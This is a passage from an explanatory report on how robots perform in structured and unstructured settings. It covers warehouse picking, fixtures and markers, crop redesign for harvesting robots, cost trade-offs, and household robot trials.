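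The selection cut the share of requests for which the robot could not find a safe plan from more than 60% to below 20%. Between January and March 2025, the robot received 6,561 requests that had passed the check. It gave up on 19.4% at the planning stage, most often because it could find no way to grip the item without a collision or because another item was in the way. It attempted 5,157 picks and completed 4,690, which was 90.9% of its attempts and 71.5% of all the requests assigned to it.

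The 91% figure therefore excludes many of the situations the robot could not handle. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the robot's grip but not for planning a warehouse, where somebody has to complete every order.

In about two-thirds of the failed picks, the item stayed in the bin. In about a quarter, the robot pulled out more than one item, often because the target dragged its neighbour along. This is a particular risk with shelves. Gravity holds the other items down when a robot lifts one out of a box, but nothing holds them back when it pulls one off a shelf. The robot also occasionally chose the wrong item, for example when black and white versions of the same earbuds were in one bin. Damage was rare, but the hook that opens the elastic bands sometimes crushed an item.

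A camera on the arm made the robot more reliable by tracking the items ten times a second during each pick. If the suction cup lost its grip, the robot could find the item again and retry. Park and colleagues calculate that the success rate would have been 86% without these corrections. The controlled surroundings had removed much of the variation, but an arm touching a crowded bin creates more with every movement, which a photograph taken beforehand cannot show.

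People and robots divide the rest of the work by height. In Spokane and Hamburg, Vulcan handles the top rows of the pods, about eight feet up, and items just above the floor. Workers handle the middle rows, so they spend less time standing on stepladders or bending down. Amazon says in its announcement of the robot that Vulcan can pick and stow about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses and can signal for a person when it cannot move something. The arms pick and stow in separate work cells, although Amazon describes Vulcan as working "alongside" employees. People feed in stock, fill the orders that Vulcan cannot, and deal with its failures.

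Aaron Parness, who leads the Vulcan project, doesn't expect the robot to take over all stowing and picking. RetailWire quotes him as saying that if Vulcan had to do every stow and pick, "it would never happen". Kiva also relied on people for grasping, but with Vulcan they now handle only the more difficult grasps. Amazon expected to more than double its number of robotic arms during 2026 and to extend the use of Vulcan in 2027.

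### Congestion, stoppages and fires

When Vulcan does not complete a request, a mobile robot has to take the pod to a station with a human picker. Park and colleagues warn that these extra trips could cause congestion. If each of the 28.5% of requests Vulcan did not complete needed another trip, 100 requests would take up to 129 pod visits. The true number would be lower, since one visit can serve several requests.

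Warehouses have the least room for extra trips when orders peak. Enright and Wurman note that online retailers often get a rush of orders in the afternoon that must ship the same day, and the weeks before Christmas put similar pressure on a whole building. Adding robots may not help, because they compete for the same paths and stations, but better traffic control does. Amazon says its DeepFleet software cuts the robots' travel time by 10%, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*.

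Robots also break down, but Wurman and colleagues emphasize that a Kiva system has no single point of failure, since a broken drive unit doesn't stop the rest of the floor as a broken conveyor would. A stuck robot blocks only a few squares of the grid until help comes. On a visit to Amazon's newer warehouses, a Fortune reporter saw a worker use a joystick to move a malfunctioning mobile robot (Fortune, 2024).

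That resilience does not extend to a robot that catches fire. Ocado, a British online grocer, stores its goods in crates stacked beneath a large metal grid. Robots run on rails along the top and lift out the crates they need. This layout removes even more variation than Kiva's, because the rails fix the robots' paths and there are no aisles for people. It also packs a lot of stock and many battery-powered robots close together.

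In February 2019, a fire destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in southern England, which had provided about a tenth of the company's capacity. Ocado traced the fire to an electrical fault in a battery-charging unit, which ignited a robot's plastic lid. In July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, in south-east London, and started another fire. Ocado said this fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, but the company had to stop work at the site for several days and cancel thousands of orders.

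The Andover fire started with faulty equipment, and the Erith fire with a collision between machines in a space that Ocado controlled completely. Neither involved an unfamiliar object or a situation the robots' software failed to recognize. Fixed rails and central control make collisions rare but not impossible, and a dense grid makes the few that occur more damaging. Removing plastic lids and adding heat sensors, sprinklers and fire breaks would limit the damage, though none of these measures would make the robots better at their ordinary work.

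Two fires are too few to estimate a failure rate, and conventional warehouses burn down too. As with San Francisco's blackout, routine operation is a poor guide to the risk, even over millions of crate movements.

### Injuries to workers

Amazon argues that its robots make warehouses safer. Mobile robots haul heavy loads and save workers miles of walking, and Vulcan keeps workers off stepladders. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a 2026 letter to shareholders, quoted by The Robot Report, that robots would automate movements that cause "strains and injuries".

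These benefits are plausible, but the same design can also put workers at risk of strain injuries. Before Kiva, a picker spent much of the day walking between shelves. At a Kiva station, the picker stands still while a new pod face arrives as often as every six seconds. At 600 picks an hour, a picker would reach into a pod 4,800 times in an eight-hour shift. The system has removed variety from the worker's movements as well as the robot's, and repeating one movement thousands of times is a well-known cause of such injuries.

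The evidence on injury rates conflicts. In 2020 the investigative news organization Reveal analysed Amazon's internal records for 2016 to 2019 from 150 warehouses, and found that serious injuries were about 50% more common at sites with robots. Amazon disputed Reveal's interpretation, and later said that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries per hour worked than its other sites, and 18% fewer injuries that led to time off.

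*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, found that both sides may be partly right. It compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses and reported about 40% fewer severe injuries at the robotic ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries. This is what one would expect if robots took over the dangerous lifting and climbing while the remaining work became faster and more repetitive. It may also explain part of Reveal's result, because Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to either lighter duties or time off.

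All of these figures compare different buildings, so robots may not be the cause of the differences. BTW Media makes this objection to Amazon's comparisons, and it also applies to Reveal's. Robotic sites may be newer, handle smaller goods, hire less experienced staff or set higher targets. A stronger test would measure how injury rates changed at warehouses where Amazon installed robots, and compare that with the change at similar warehouses without robots over the same period.

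The pace of work would need separate attention in such a test because managers choose it. They could use the walking time that robots save to lengthen the intervals between pods or to move workers between tasks during a shift. But Kiva was designed to keep pickers as busy as possible with as little equipment as possible, so the projected payback depended on using that time for more picks. A warehouse that slowed its stations to protect workers would take longer to recover the cost of its robots.

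## Standardized fixtures, markers and reshaped crops

Kiva redesigned whole buildings around its robots, but a factory can get much of the same benefit from a fixture, a device that holds or presents an object in a known position. A fixture can be as simple as a steel plate with a few pins in it, and it changes only the space immediately around the object.

### How a fixture replaces perception

A rigid object can slide in three directions and turn about three axes, so a fixture must stop six movements. For a block-shaped part, engineers usually do this with six points of contact. The part sits on three pins, which set its height and stop it from tipping. A worker pushes it sideways against two more pins, which stop it from turning, then slides it along them until it meets the sixth pin. A clamp holds it there. A robot can then drill or weld the part without a camera, because the pins determine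 where the part is. A jig also guides the tool, for example with a steel sleeve that steers the drill.

In Horswill's terms, the robot now relies on two habitat constraints, clean pins and parts of consistent shape. If a metal chip 0.1 mm thick lodges against one of two side pins 100 mm apart, the part turns by a thousandth of a radian, and a hole 300 mm away moves by 0.3 mm. A robot that cannot sense the error will keep working in the wrong place.

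Whether 0.3 mm matters depends on the job. Suppose a robot has to put a 10 mm wide pin into a 10.2 mm wide hole. The pin goes straight in only if its centre is within 0.1 mm of the hole's centre. Designers often cut a bevel around such holes. If the bevel is 1 mm wide and the robot's wrist can give a little sideways, a pin that lands on the slope slides in, so the tolerance grows to 1.1 mm.

If the errors in the two horizontal directions are independent and each follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of missing a tolerance t is

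e^(−t² / 2σ²)

| Standard deviation of the error | Failures without a bevel (t = 0.1 mm) | Failures with a bevel (t = 1.1 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 99.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 mm | 98% | 9% |
| 0.25 mm | 92% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 0.05 mm | 14% | practically none |

With the bevel, halving the error from 0.5 to 0.25 mm makes failures about 1,400 times rarer. A more accurate fixture or a better camera could halve the error. The product's designer could get a similar result without changing the robot or the fixture by making the bevel 1 mm wider. At an error of 0.5 mm, that would reduce failures from 9% to about 1 in 6,800.

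The formula covers only ordinary scatter. If one part in 5,000 arrives with a chip stuck to it or a missing hole, the robot will fail at least that often, however accurate the fixture is. Once a fixture has removed the common errors, most of the remaining failures come from faults like these.

### Feeders and standard containers

Parts have to be loaded into a fixture, and small ones usually arrive loose in a box. A bowl feeder sorts them with a vibrating bowl that has a spiral track around its inner wall. The vibration moves parts such as screws or bottle caps up the track in single file. At one point the track narrows, so any part lying the wrong way falls back into the bowl and starts again. If a quarter of the parts lie correctly, the track has to carry 240 a minute to deliver 60. The robot at the end always receives the next part in the same position.

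In 1993, the roboticist Ken Goldberg proved that a gripper with two parallel jaws can bring any flat polygonal part into a known orientation without sensors, apart from ambiguities due to the part's symmetry. The jaws squeeze the part at a planned series of angles, and each squeeze leaves fewer orientations possible.

These methods suit long production runs. A bowl's track usually fits only one type of part, so a new product may need a new bowl. One bent screw can also jam the track and stop every screw behind it.

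Standard containers are useful where the contents vary too much for a feeder. The common European pallet measures 1,200 by 800 mm, so four 600 by 400 mm crates cover it exactly. A robotic forklift only has to find the pallet's openings, whatever goods are on top, much as Kiva's robots can carry a pod full of anything. Shipping containers have standard corner fittings for the same reason. Because thousands of companies use the same dimensions, no single robot owner has to pay for the standard or persuade every supplier to adopt it. But pallets wear out, and a broken board or a loose flap of plastic wrap across an opening creates a situation the standard was supposed to prevent.

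### Fiducial markers

A fiducial marker lets a robot locate an object that isn't held in place. Kiva's robots used markers on the floor, and engineers also put them on shelves, charging stations and tools. A typical marker is a black square with a grid of black and white cells inside. Software finds the square's four corners, reads the cells to identify the marker, and calculates the camera's position from the marker's known size and apparent shape.

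Markers can be identified very reliably. The 36h11 family of AprilTag, a widely used type of marker, has 36 cells, which allow about 69 billion patterns. Only 587 of them are valid, and any two of those differ in at least 11 cells however they are rotated. Even if the software tolerates two misread cells, a random pattern in a black frame has about a 1 in 44,000 chance of being read as a valid marker.

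Position is harder to estimate, especially distance. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a marker 100 mm wide appears 100 pixels wide from one metre away and 20 pixels wide from five metres. An error of 0.2 pixels in the measured width shifts the estimated distance by 2 mm at one metre and 50 mm at five. The same error in the marker's position in the image shifts the sideways estimate by only 0.2 mm at one metre and 1 mm at five.

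Bac (2015), in *Improving obstacle awareness for robotic harvesting of sweet-pepper*, measured a similar difference using plants' support wires as improvised markers for the stems, which the robot had to find among the leaves. With a pair of cameras, the robot located stems to within about 4 mm in depth and 0.5 mm in width and height. An earlier version, which took its two pictures one after the other, had errors of up to 4.5 cm.

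Markers can fail when a hand covers one corner, when glare or dirt obscures them, or when motion blurs the image. If a robot passes the 100 mm marker at one metre per second with a camera exposure of a hundredth of a second, the image smears by 10 pixels, nearly the width of a cell. The software may also misjudge which way a small marker is tilted when it faces the camera almost squarely, because a slight tilt to the left looks much like a slight tilt to the right.

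These faults often make the marker unreadable, so the robot can at least detect the problem and stop. A readable marker that is the wrong size or in the wrong place is more dangerous, because the robot will act on it. If someone prints a marker 5% too small, a robot two metres away will overestimate the distance by about 10 cm. If a cleaner moves a charging station's marker to another wall, the robot will still read it and drive to the wrong spot.

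### Lifts and doors that robots can call

Some building equipment can report its own state, so a robot doesn't have to observe it. To use an ordinary lift, a delivery robot must find the button, press it, notice which car has arrived and identify the floor it has reached. If it got each step right 99% of the time, it would fail on about 4% of trips. In a hospital where robots made 100 trips a day, that would be about four failures a day.

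With an electronic connection, the robot's software sends a request to the lift's controller, which dispatches a car and reports when the doors are open at the right floor. The controller holds the doors until the robot confirms that it is inside. Automatic doors can work the same way, so the robot does not have to turn handles. Hospital delivery robots have used such connections for years.

The robot still has to check the lift for people and cross the gap at the threshold. It also depends on the network and on the lift's rules. During a fire alarm, lifts commonly return to a set floor and stop taking calls. If the connection fails, every robot that needs a lift is stuck at once, much like Waymo's cars during San Francisco's blackout. A robot that could press the button would be less reliable on an ordinary day but might still work when the connection is down.

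### Pepper plants with fewer leaves

Fruit-picking experiments show most clearly how much an object's surroundings affect a robot's performance, because researchers can change the plants and keep the same robot. Growers can remove the leaves in front of a pepper, even though they cannot put it in a fixture while it is growing.

In June 2014, Bac's team tested a pepper-harvesting robot in a commercial greenhouse, first on the crop as it was and then on plants without the obstructing leaves and clusters of fruit. The robot used two grippers. The "Fin Ray" had flexible fingers and a pair of scissors. The "Lip-type" held the pepper with a suction cup and cut the stalk by closing two lips, one of which carried a knife.

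| Gripper | Ripe peppers picked in the existing crop | Ripe peppers picked in the simplified crop |
|---|---|---|
| Fin Ray | 3 of 47 (6%) | 12 of 47 (26%) |
| Lip-type | 1 of 43 (2%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |

*Performance Evaluation of a Harvesting Robot for Sweet Pepper* (2017) reports that the improvement was significant. Cutting improved most with the Lip-type gripper, whose success rate at cutting the peppers it held rose about eightfold, to 76%. In the existing crop, fruit hanging below the target had sometimes blocked the gripper's lower lip.

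The leaves probably do not account for the whole difference, because the team tested the two kinds of crop on different days. The robot found more of the fruit in the simplified crop, but the improvement was 40% in the tests with the Fin Ray gripper and only 18% in those with the Lip-type gripper. The gripper is not used to find fruit, so something else must have differed. Bac suggests that it was the plants or the sunlight, which was weaker when the team tested the Fin Ray on the simplified crop.

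In the simplified crop, the robot damaged about as many peppers as before, and the share of stems that the Fin Ray gripper damaged rose from 4% to 13%. A damaged stem is worse than a missed pepper because the plant may stop producing. The robot took about 94 seconds per fruit, but the project estimated that a robot costing up to €196,000 would pay off only if it picked 95% of the ripe fruit at six seconds each.

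Removing the leaves also takes labor. Bac notes that tomato and cucumber growers already do this as part of caring for their plants, which may partly explain why earlier robots had picked 50% of tomatoes and 74% of cucumbers. Pepper growers would have to pay for the extra work, and their plants would lose the leaves.

*Development of a sweet pepper harvesting robot* (Arad, Balendonck and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of SWEEPER, a later pepper robot from an overlapping team, on 262 fruits over four weeks. SWEEPER picked 18% of the fruits in the existing crop and 61% in the conditions that suited it best, averaging 24 seconds per fruit. Better engineering had roughly tripled the success rate in an existing crop since 2014, though the comparison between the two robots is rough because the greenhouses and varieties differed. Better growing conditions more than tripled SWEEPER's rate again.

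An Australian trial found a smaller effect. *Autonomous Sweet Pepper Harvesting for Protected Cropping Systems* (Lehnert, English and colleagues, 2017) reports success rates of 46% for the unmodified crop and 58% for the modified one, or 11 and 14 of the 24 peppers in the trial. The researchers removed leaves or moved a pepper only after the robot had failed repeatedly, so the higher figure reflects extra attempts as well as easier fruit. The unmodified crop was already fairly orderly, with plants growing in flat rows under a cover that softened the sunlight.

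The pepper variety may have mattered more than the leaves. In the first trial, with the variety Claire, the robot cut 92% of the peppers from the plant but gripped only 58%. Before the second trial, the researchers improved how it chose where to grip and added a sensor to detect failed grips. It then gripped 81% but cut only 42%, and its overall success fell to 42% despite these changes. Lehnert and colleagues blame the new variety, Redjet, which had shorter, thicker stalks and more fruit growing inside the foliage.

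Leaves still hinder picking robots several years after these trials. *HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026) describes a robot that picked 88.5% of lightly covered test fruit and 76% of heavily covered fruit. Heavier cover roughly doubled both the failure rate, from 11.5% to 24%, and the average picking time. The fruit hung from magnets, which made it easy to detach but also easy to knock off before the gripper closed. Because the trial used the same control method for different amounts of cover, it measures the effect of leaves more directly than the pepper trials, though on a simpler task.

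### Apple trees in walls and spindles

Many apple growers now plant "fruiting walls", rows of trees that they prune and tie into a thin vertical sheet. This puts most of the fruit near the surface, where a robot can see and reach it.

Robots have improved alongside these orchards. A group at Michigan State University built an apple-picking robot that succeeded 52.1% of the time in field tests published in 2022. A later version succeeded 65.2% to 82.4% of the time, depending on how complex the canopy was. The group then built a two-armed machine. Each arm is a hollow tube with a soft suction cup that, like the bevel around a hole, reduces the need for accurate positioning. The cup works even if its centre is 1.5 cm from the centre of the apple. It does not have to line up with the stem, so the software needs only the apple's position, not its orientation.

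*Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the robot in two Michigan orchards in 2024. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesigned version that the group took to Washington State in 2025.

| Season and variety | Shape of the trees | Success rate |
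|---|---|---|
| 2024, Gala | Fruiting wall | 80.7% of apples attempted |
| 2024, Fuji | Upright shoots from a low horizontal trunk | 79.7% of apples attempted |
| 2025, Nicoter | Fruiting wall | About 80% of attempts |
| 2025, Envy | Tall spindle, a slender tree with short side branches | About 80% of attempts |

Tree shape made almost no difference in either season, possibly because the robot had become good enough to cope with all of these shapes. Every orchard had a modern, narrow canopy, so the trials do not show how the robot would do on old, round trees. Variety, weather and location also changed along with the shape, and could have hidden a real difference.

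A success rate also leaves out apples that the robot never tried to pick, so it can stay the same even if a canopy hides more fruit and more apples remain on the tree. In 2025, the robot made about 15 attempts at each stop among the spindle trees and eight along the wall. The spindle trees may have had more apples at each stop, required more retries, or both.

The researchers counted success differently in the two seasons. In 2024, an apple counted as picked even if it took several attempts, and only 423 of 607 apples (70%) came off on the first attempt. In 2025, they counted each attempt, and 80% of 1,738 succeeded. This suggests a real improvement, although the orchards were different. The researchers also left out about a fifth of the roughly 250 positions they tried because they were still adjusting the machine there.

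Foliage remained the main obstacle. The researchers reviewed videos from 2024 and linked 207 failures to leaves or branches hiding the fruit and 159 to clusters of apples, with some failures in both groups. They linked 101 to strong sunlight, even though the robot carried its own sunshade. The redesigned robot no longer had the sunlight problem, but it still failed on apples behind dense leaves.

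The robot in *Robotic Harvesting of Apples Using ROS2* (2026) picked every artificial apple from artificial trees in a laboratory, but only 75–80% of the real apples it tried to pick in an Idaho orchard. Its developers saw better results after the orchard's owner pruned the trees, but did not publish separate figures for before and after. Backlighting made some apples too dark to recognize, and small ones slipped out of the gripper.

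*OrchardBench* (2026) found that a robot in simulated orchards succeeded on about 55% of attempts in the middle of the canopy, but only 37–42% in the upper and lower outer parts. The robot also knocked about six apples per tree to the ground. A tree with more of its fruit in the middle would raise that robot's success rate without any change to its software.

Robots can still fail to pick fruit from an orderly canopy. Kiwifruit hang below a flat overhead canopy, where a robot can approach them from underneath, but *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reports that a robot picked only 56% of them in 2018, against a goal of 80%. Its hand bumped into neighbouring fruit and sometimes pulled so hard that the whole canopy shook and other kiwifruit fell.

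Clusters are a problem only for a robot that picks one fruit at a time. *CLASP* (2026) describes a blueberry robot with a soft rolling gripper that harvests from a whole cluster, so its developers didn't have to change the plant. The robot succeeded on 23 of 25 clusters in the field, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 99%.

### What the harvest trials measure

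All of these trials measure ordinary success rates. A robot that misses one apple in five is failing in common situations, such as when a leaf covers the fruit, rather than in rare ones. Clearing leaves may also prevent rare failures, since leaves can tangle with a gripper in many ways, but none of these trials was large enough to show it. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 picks, a researcher would need about 30,000 picks in a row without a failure. At the 7.5 seconds each arm took per apple in 2025, one arm could make that many picks in about 63 hours, but building a robot that could pass the test is harder than running it.

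The missed fruit also limits how much labour a robot saves. If it picks 80% of an orchard's apples, people still have to visit nearly every tree for the rest, so their hours will fall by less than 80%. In SWEEPER's best conditions, people would still have had to pick 39% of the peppers. Growers who want to reshape an orchard must also wait years for new trees.

Robots can also damage the fruit, and the amount of damage can depend on the variety. In Michigan, 98% of the EverCrisp apples that the 2025 robot picked made the top US grade, but only 84.7% of the Pink Lady apples did. Passing hand-picked Pink Lady apples through the robot's conveyors did little harm, so the picking itself was probably responsible. In Washington, about a third of the robot-picked apples inspected had lost their stems.

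### Tomato flowers edited for a robot

Plant breeders can change the shape of the plant itself, and they did so for harvesting machines long before there were fruit-picking robots. *Redesigning the Tomato Fruit Shape for Mechanized Production* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports that machines were harvesting most processing tomatoes by the 1970s, helped by varieties with long fruit that resisted crushing. Breeding fresh-market tomatoes for machines has been harder because flavour and nutritional quality tend to suffer.

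In 2025, a Chinese team changed the tomato's flower to suit a pollinating robot. Seed companies cross two parent lines to produce hybrid plants, which often grow better than either parent. This is difficult with tomatoes because they normally pollinate themselves. The stigma, which receives the pollen, sits inside a tube formed by the flower's five stamens, according to Inf'OGM, a French organization that criticizes the project as part of a "headlong rush toward technology". A worker has to remove the stamens before they release pollen, then brush pollen from the other parent onto the stigma. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Crop Matchmakers* (2025), manual pollination accounts for over 25% of the cost of breeding fresh-market tomatoes in China, and removing the stamens takes 40% of that labour.

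Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Crop Flower Morphology Facilitates Robotization of Cross-Pollination and Speed Breeding*, used gene editing to make flowers easier for a robot to cross-pollinate. The edited flowers produce no working pollen, so nobody has to remove their stamens, and their stigmas stick out where a robot can reach them. A mobile robot finds a stigma with its cameras, calculates its position and gently brushes pollen onto the tip. The exposed stigma also serves as a natural fiducial marker for sterile plants, so the robot can identify them by sight instead of waiting for a DNA test.

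Xie and colleagues report that the robot was about as efficient as manual pollination. Gehrke and Puchta (2025) add in their commentary, *CRISPR meets AI-based robotics*, that its success rate was "somewhat lower". Such a robot can still be useful, because it can work day and night and a failed attempt wastes little more than one flower.

People who pollinated the edited flowers by hand took less than half the usual time and got just as much fruit. This is the clearest evidence that the flower's shape matters, because the workers used no robot. It also complicates the case for the robot, since a seed company could save more than half of its hand-pollination labour just by planting the edited tomatoes. In soybeans, a similar edit cut manual pollination time by 76%.

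Editing the flower removes the problem from every plant of that line, so nobody has to prepare plants individually for the robot. The edit had little effect on yield or seed quality, and crosses with five other tomato lines produced vigorous hybrids. In a commentary covered in the University of Queensland's *Co-designing biology and technology unlocks automated plant breeding* (2025), Yasmine Lam and Lee Hickey consider the work a way around a major bottleneck in plant breeding.

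Flowers may be easier to redesign than whole plants. The Chinese team exposed the stigma by altering a single gene, and many other crops have related genes. Gehrke and Puchta warn that clustered growth and dense foliage still limit automation, and that more complex traits remain difficult to engineer. Clustered growth and dense foliage also caused the pepper robots to fail.

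## When to change the surroundings and when to change the robot

Most changes to a robot's surroundings cost money at every site, though some, such as a seed company's edit to a tomato line, have to be made only once. A second warehouse needs its own flat floor, standard shelves and barriers, and its owner has to maintain them. A more general robot costs much more to develop, but its maker can then use the same software in any number of places. Which option is cheaper depends mainly on the number of sites and the cost of the robot's failures.

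### A break-even calculation

Suppose it costs R to redesign a site and M a year to maintain the new design for T years. A general robot costs D to develop and A to adapt to each site, and its extra failures cost F a year at each site. The general robot becomes cheaper when the number of sites exceeds

D / (R + M × T − A − F × T)

If the amount in brackets is zero or negative, the general robot never becomes cheaper.

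This example uses invented numbers for a chain of warehouses. Redesigning each warehouse costs $300,000, plus $40,000 a year in upkeep, for a total of $500,000 over five years. The general robot costs $200 million to develop and $20,000 to adapt to each warehouse. It handles 4 million items a year in each one and fails on 1% of them, whereas a simpler robot in a redesigned warehouse would fail on 0.1%. At $1 per failure, the extra 36,000 failures a year cost $180,000 over five years. The general robot therefore costs $200,000 per warehouse over five years, plus the development cost.

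| Number of warehouses | Redesign every warehouse | Develop a general robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 million | $202 million |
| 667 | $333 million | $333 million |
| 5,000 | $2.5 billion | $1.2 billion |

Using the general robot in more warehouses lowers the development cost per warehouse, but not the cost of failures. At $3 per failure, the robot's extra failures would cost $540,000 per warehouse, more than the redesign, so redesigning would be cheaper for any number of warehouses.

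A home robot does far less work at each site. Suppose redesigning a home costs $10,000 plus $1,000 a year in upkeep, or $15,000 over five years, and the robot does ten tasks a day. With the same failure rates, the general robot fails about 33 more times a year. Even at $5 per failure, the extra failures cost only about $800 over five years. If the robot needs no adaptation, it saves about $14,000 per home, and the savings cover its $200 million development cost after about 14,000 homes.

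Real development costs are higher. The humanoid-robot company Figure decided to spend $1 billion in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, according to Koetsier's *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (2026). It has also committed $3.5 billion to computing power for training, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. At $14,000 per home, Figure would need about 320,000 homes to recover both sums. The United States alone has more than 130 million households, so investors can see how Figure could eventually make a profit, but they are paying long before it does. Physical Intelligence had no revenue in October 2026, when it was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026).

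Households also have less reason than warehouses to pay for a redesign. Kiva projected that its systems would pay for themselves in one to three years because its customers' sites were busy all day. Rivière and Denain estimate that a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner who charged $175 a visit. Adding a $10,000 redesign would extend that to more than three years, not counting upkeep.

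### Where robots were working in early 2026

In their February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks by how well the best available robot performs each one. They left out scripted and remotely operated robots, which excludes most industrial robots in use.

| Category | What it requires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
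| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots can do most of the task reasonably reliably in controlled settings | Sorting parcels on a conveyor, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
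| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value | Picking varied warehouse goods, navigating underwater |

None of the six household tasks had got beyond the laboratory stage, whereas warehouse picking had, helped by buildings designed around the robots. Things keep changing in a home, so a household would have to keep restoring any special arrangement.

Vulcan, the survey's main example of warehouse picking, fell well short of the 99% reliability that roboticists reported in interviews. The roboticists may have had simpler robots in mind, or counted an item as a success if the robot eventually picked it.

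Four of the five industrial tasks also fell short of deployment, so controlled surroundings were not enough on their own. Laundry gives a fairer comparison because the basic job is the same in a business and a home. DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. Physical Intelligence's robots handled more varied clothes and succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts, but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. The robots differed too, but DYNA's clients gave it an advantage by sending much the same item thousands of times.

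Underwater vehicles reached production without changes to their surroundings. They inspect pipes and cables from a distance, so a small error in position rarely matters, whereas a robot that misses a glass by ten centimetres fails to pick it up. Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomy works where the environment is either controlled or forgiving. Photographing a pipe also doesn't require manipulating objects, as washing dishes does. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that manipulation was the core unsolved problem in robotics and that solving it would unlock more than 90% of the value.

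### Robots for homes as they are

People who live in a home, or share a street or building site, use it for their own purposes, and a robot's owner often has no right to rearrange it. A tenant, for example, may not be allowed to widen a doorway. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* contrasts structured commercial tasks with a living room, where people scatter objects unpredictably and furniture leaves only narrow paths. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), calls working in places a robot has not seen before the "holy grail" of robotics.

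Homes are already structured around human bodies. Stairs suit human legs, and handles and worktops are within reach of human arms. A robot of roughly human size and shape can use these features without anyone paying to install them. This is the best argument for humanoids, although a human shape helps only with reach and movement. The robot still has to recognize and handle the objects in the room.

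In September 2026, Figure tested this approach in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026) gives the detailed results. Figure had trained its Helix 2.5 model on recordings of human behaviour and then on the three test chores, but had collected no data in the test homes. Its staff brought toys, towels and bedding that were not in the training data for those chores, and scattered or rumpled them before each trial. The robot used the beds and sofas already in the homes.

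| Chore | What counted as success | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet in place, with the duvet spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The same model without the recordings of human behaviour succeeded in only 8% of trials.

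The strict scoring hides a fairly good success rate for each object. If attempts at each toy were independent, a robot that put away all 14 toys 40% of the time would succeed with about 94% of individual toys. To tidy 99% of rooms completely, it would have to succeed with 99.93% of toys. Long chores therefore require nearly warehouse-level reliability at each step, in surroundings that nobody has standardized.

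The test also shows how a developer can turn a cost per site into a one-off cost. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed data from the place where it would work. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), Helix 2.5 matched, across all 30 homes, the success rate Helix 02 had reached at a single site, with half as much data for adapting it to the chores. But at a 56% success rate, the robot's extra failures in the earlier home example would cost about $40,000 over five years, more than the $15,000 redesign.

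A rival start-up, Sunday, has the strongest result for reliability in unseen homes, though only for folding laundry. In July 2026, it reported that its wheeled robot Memo succeeded at this more than 99% of the time in unfamiliar homes (IT之家, *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%*, 2026). That autumn, 20 households from its waiting list used Memo at home. Over several weeks, the robot folded 1,860 items in 121 sessions, with no extra training for any home and no hardware failures (周, *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, 2026).

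During the household trial, Memo worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. That figure doesn't show how many sessions needed help. If each session lasted an hour, people controlled the robot for about 15 minutes in total. The average intervention lasted less than three minutes, so there would have been at least five, or one for every 24 sessions. A household would hardly notice this, but a company with a million robots would need a large staff of remote operators.

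Memo has made part of Epoch's assessment out of date, because laundry folding now meets the survey's definition of a pilot deployment, ten months after Rivière and Denain classified it as laboratory-stage. Progress on broader housework has been slower. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reports that a San Francisco company is betting that humanoids can provide a cleaning service in cluttered homes. Experts cited in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* still expected wider adoption to take years.

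General robots may also reduce the need for structure in small factories. A workshop that changes products every month cannot justify a custom assembly line. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* describes a model from the company Generalist that can attempt a new task after watching one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without retraining. Its predecessor, GEN-1, averaged 99% success on several simple tasks. Physical Intelligence says in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that its general models substantially reduce the data and effort needed for a new task or site, but its customers still upload their own data to adapt them.

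### What practitioners find on site

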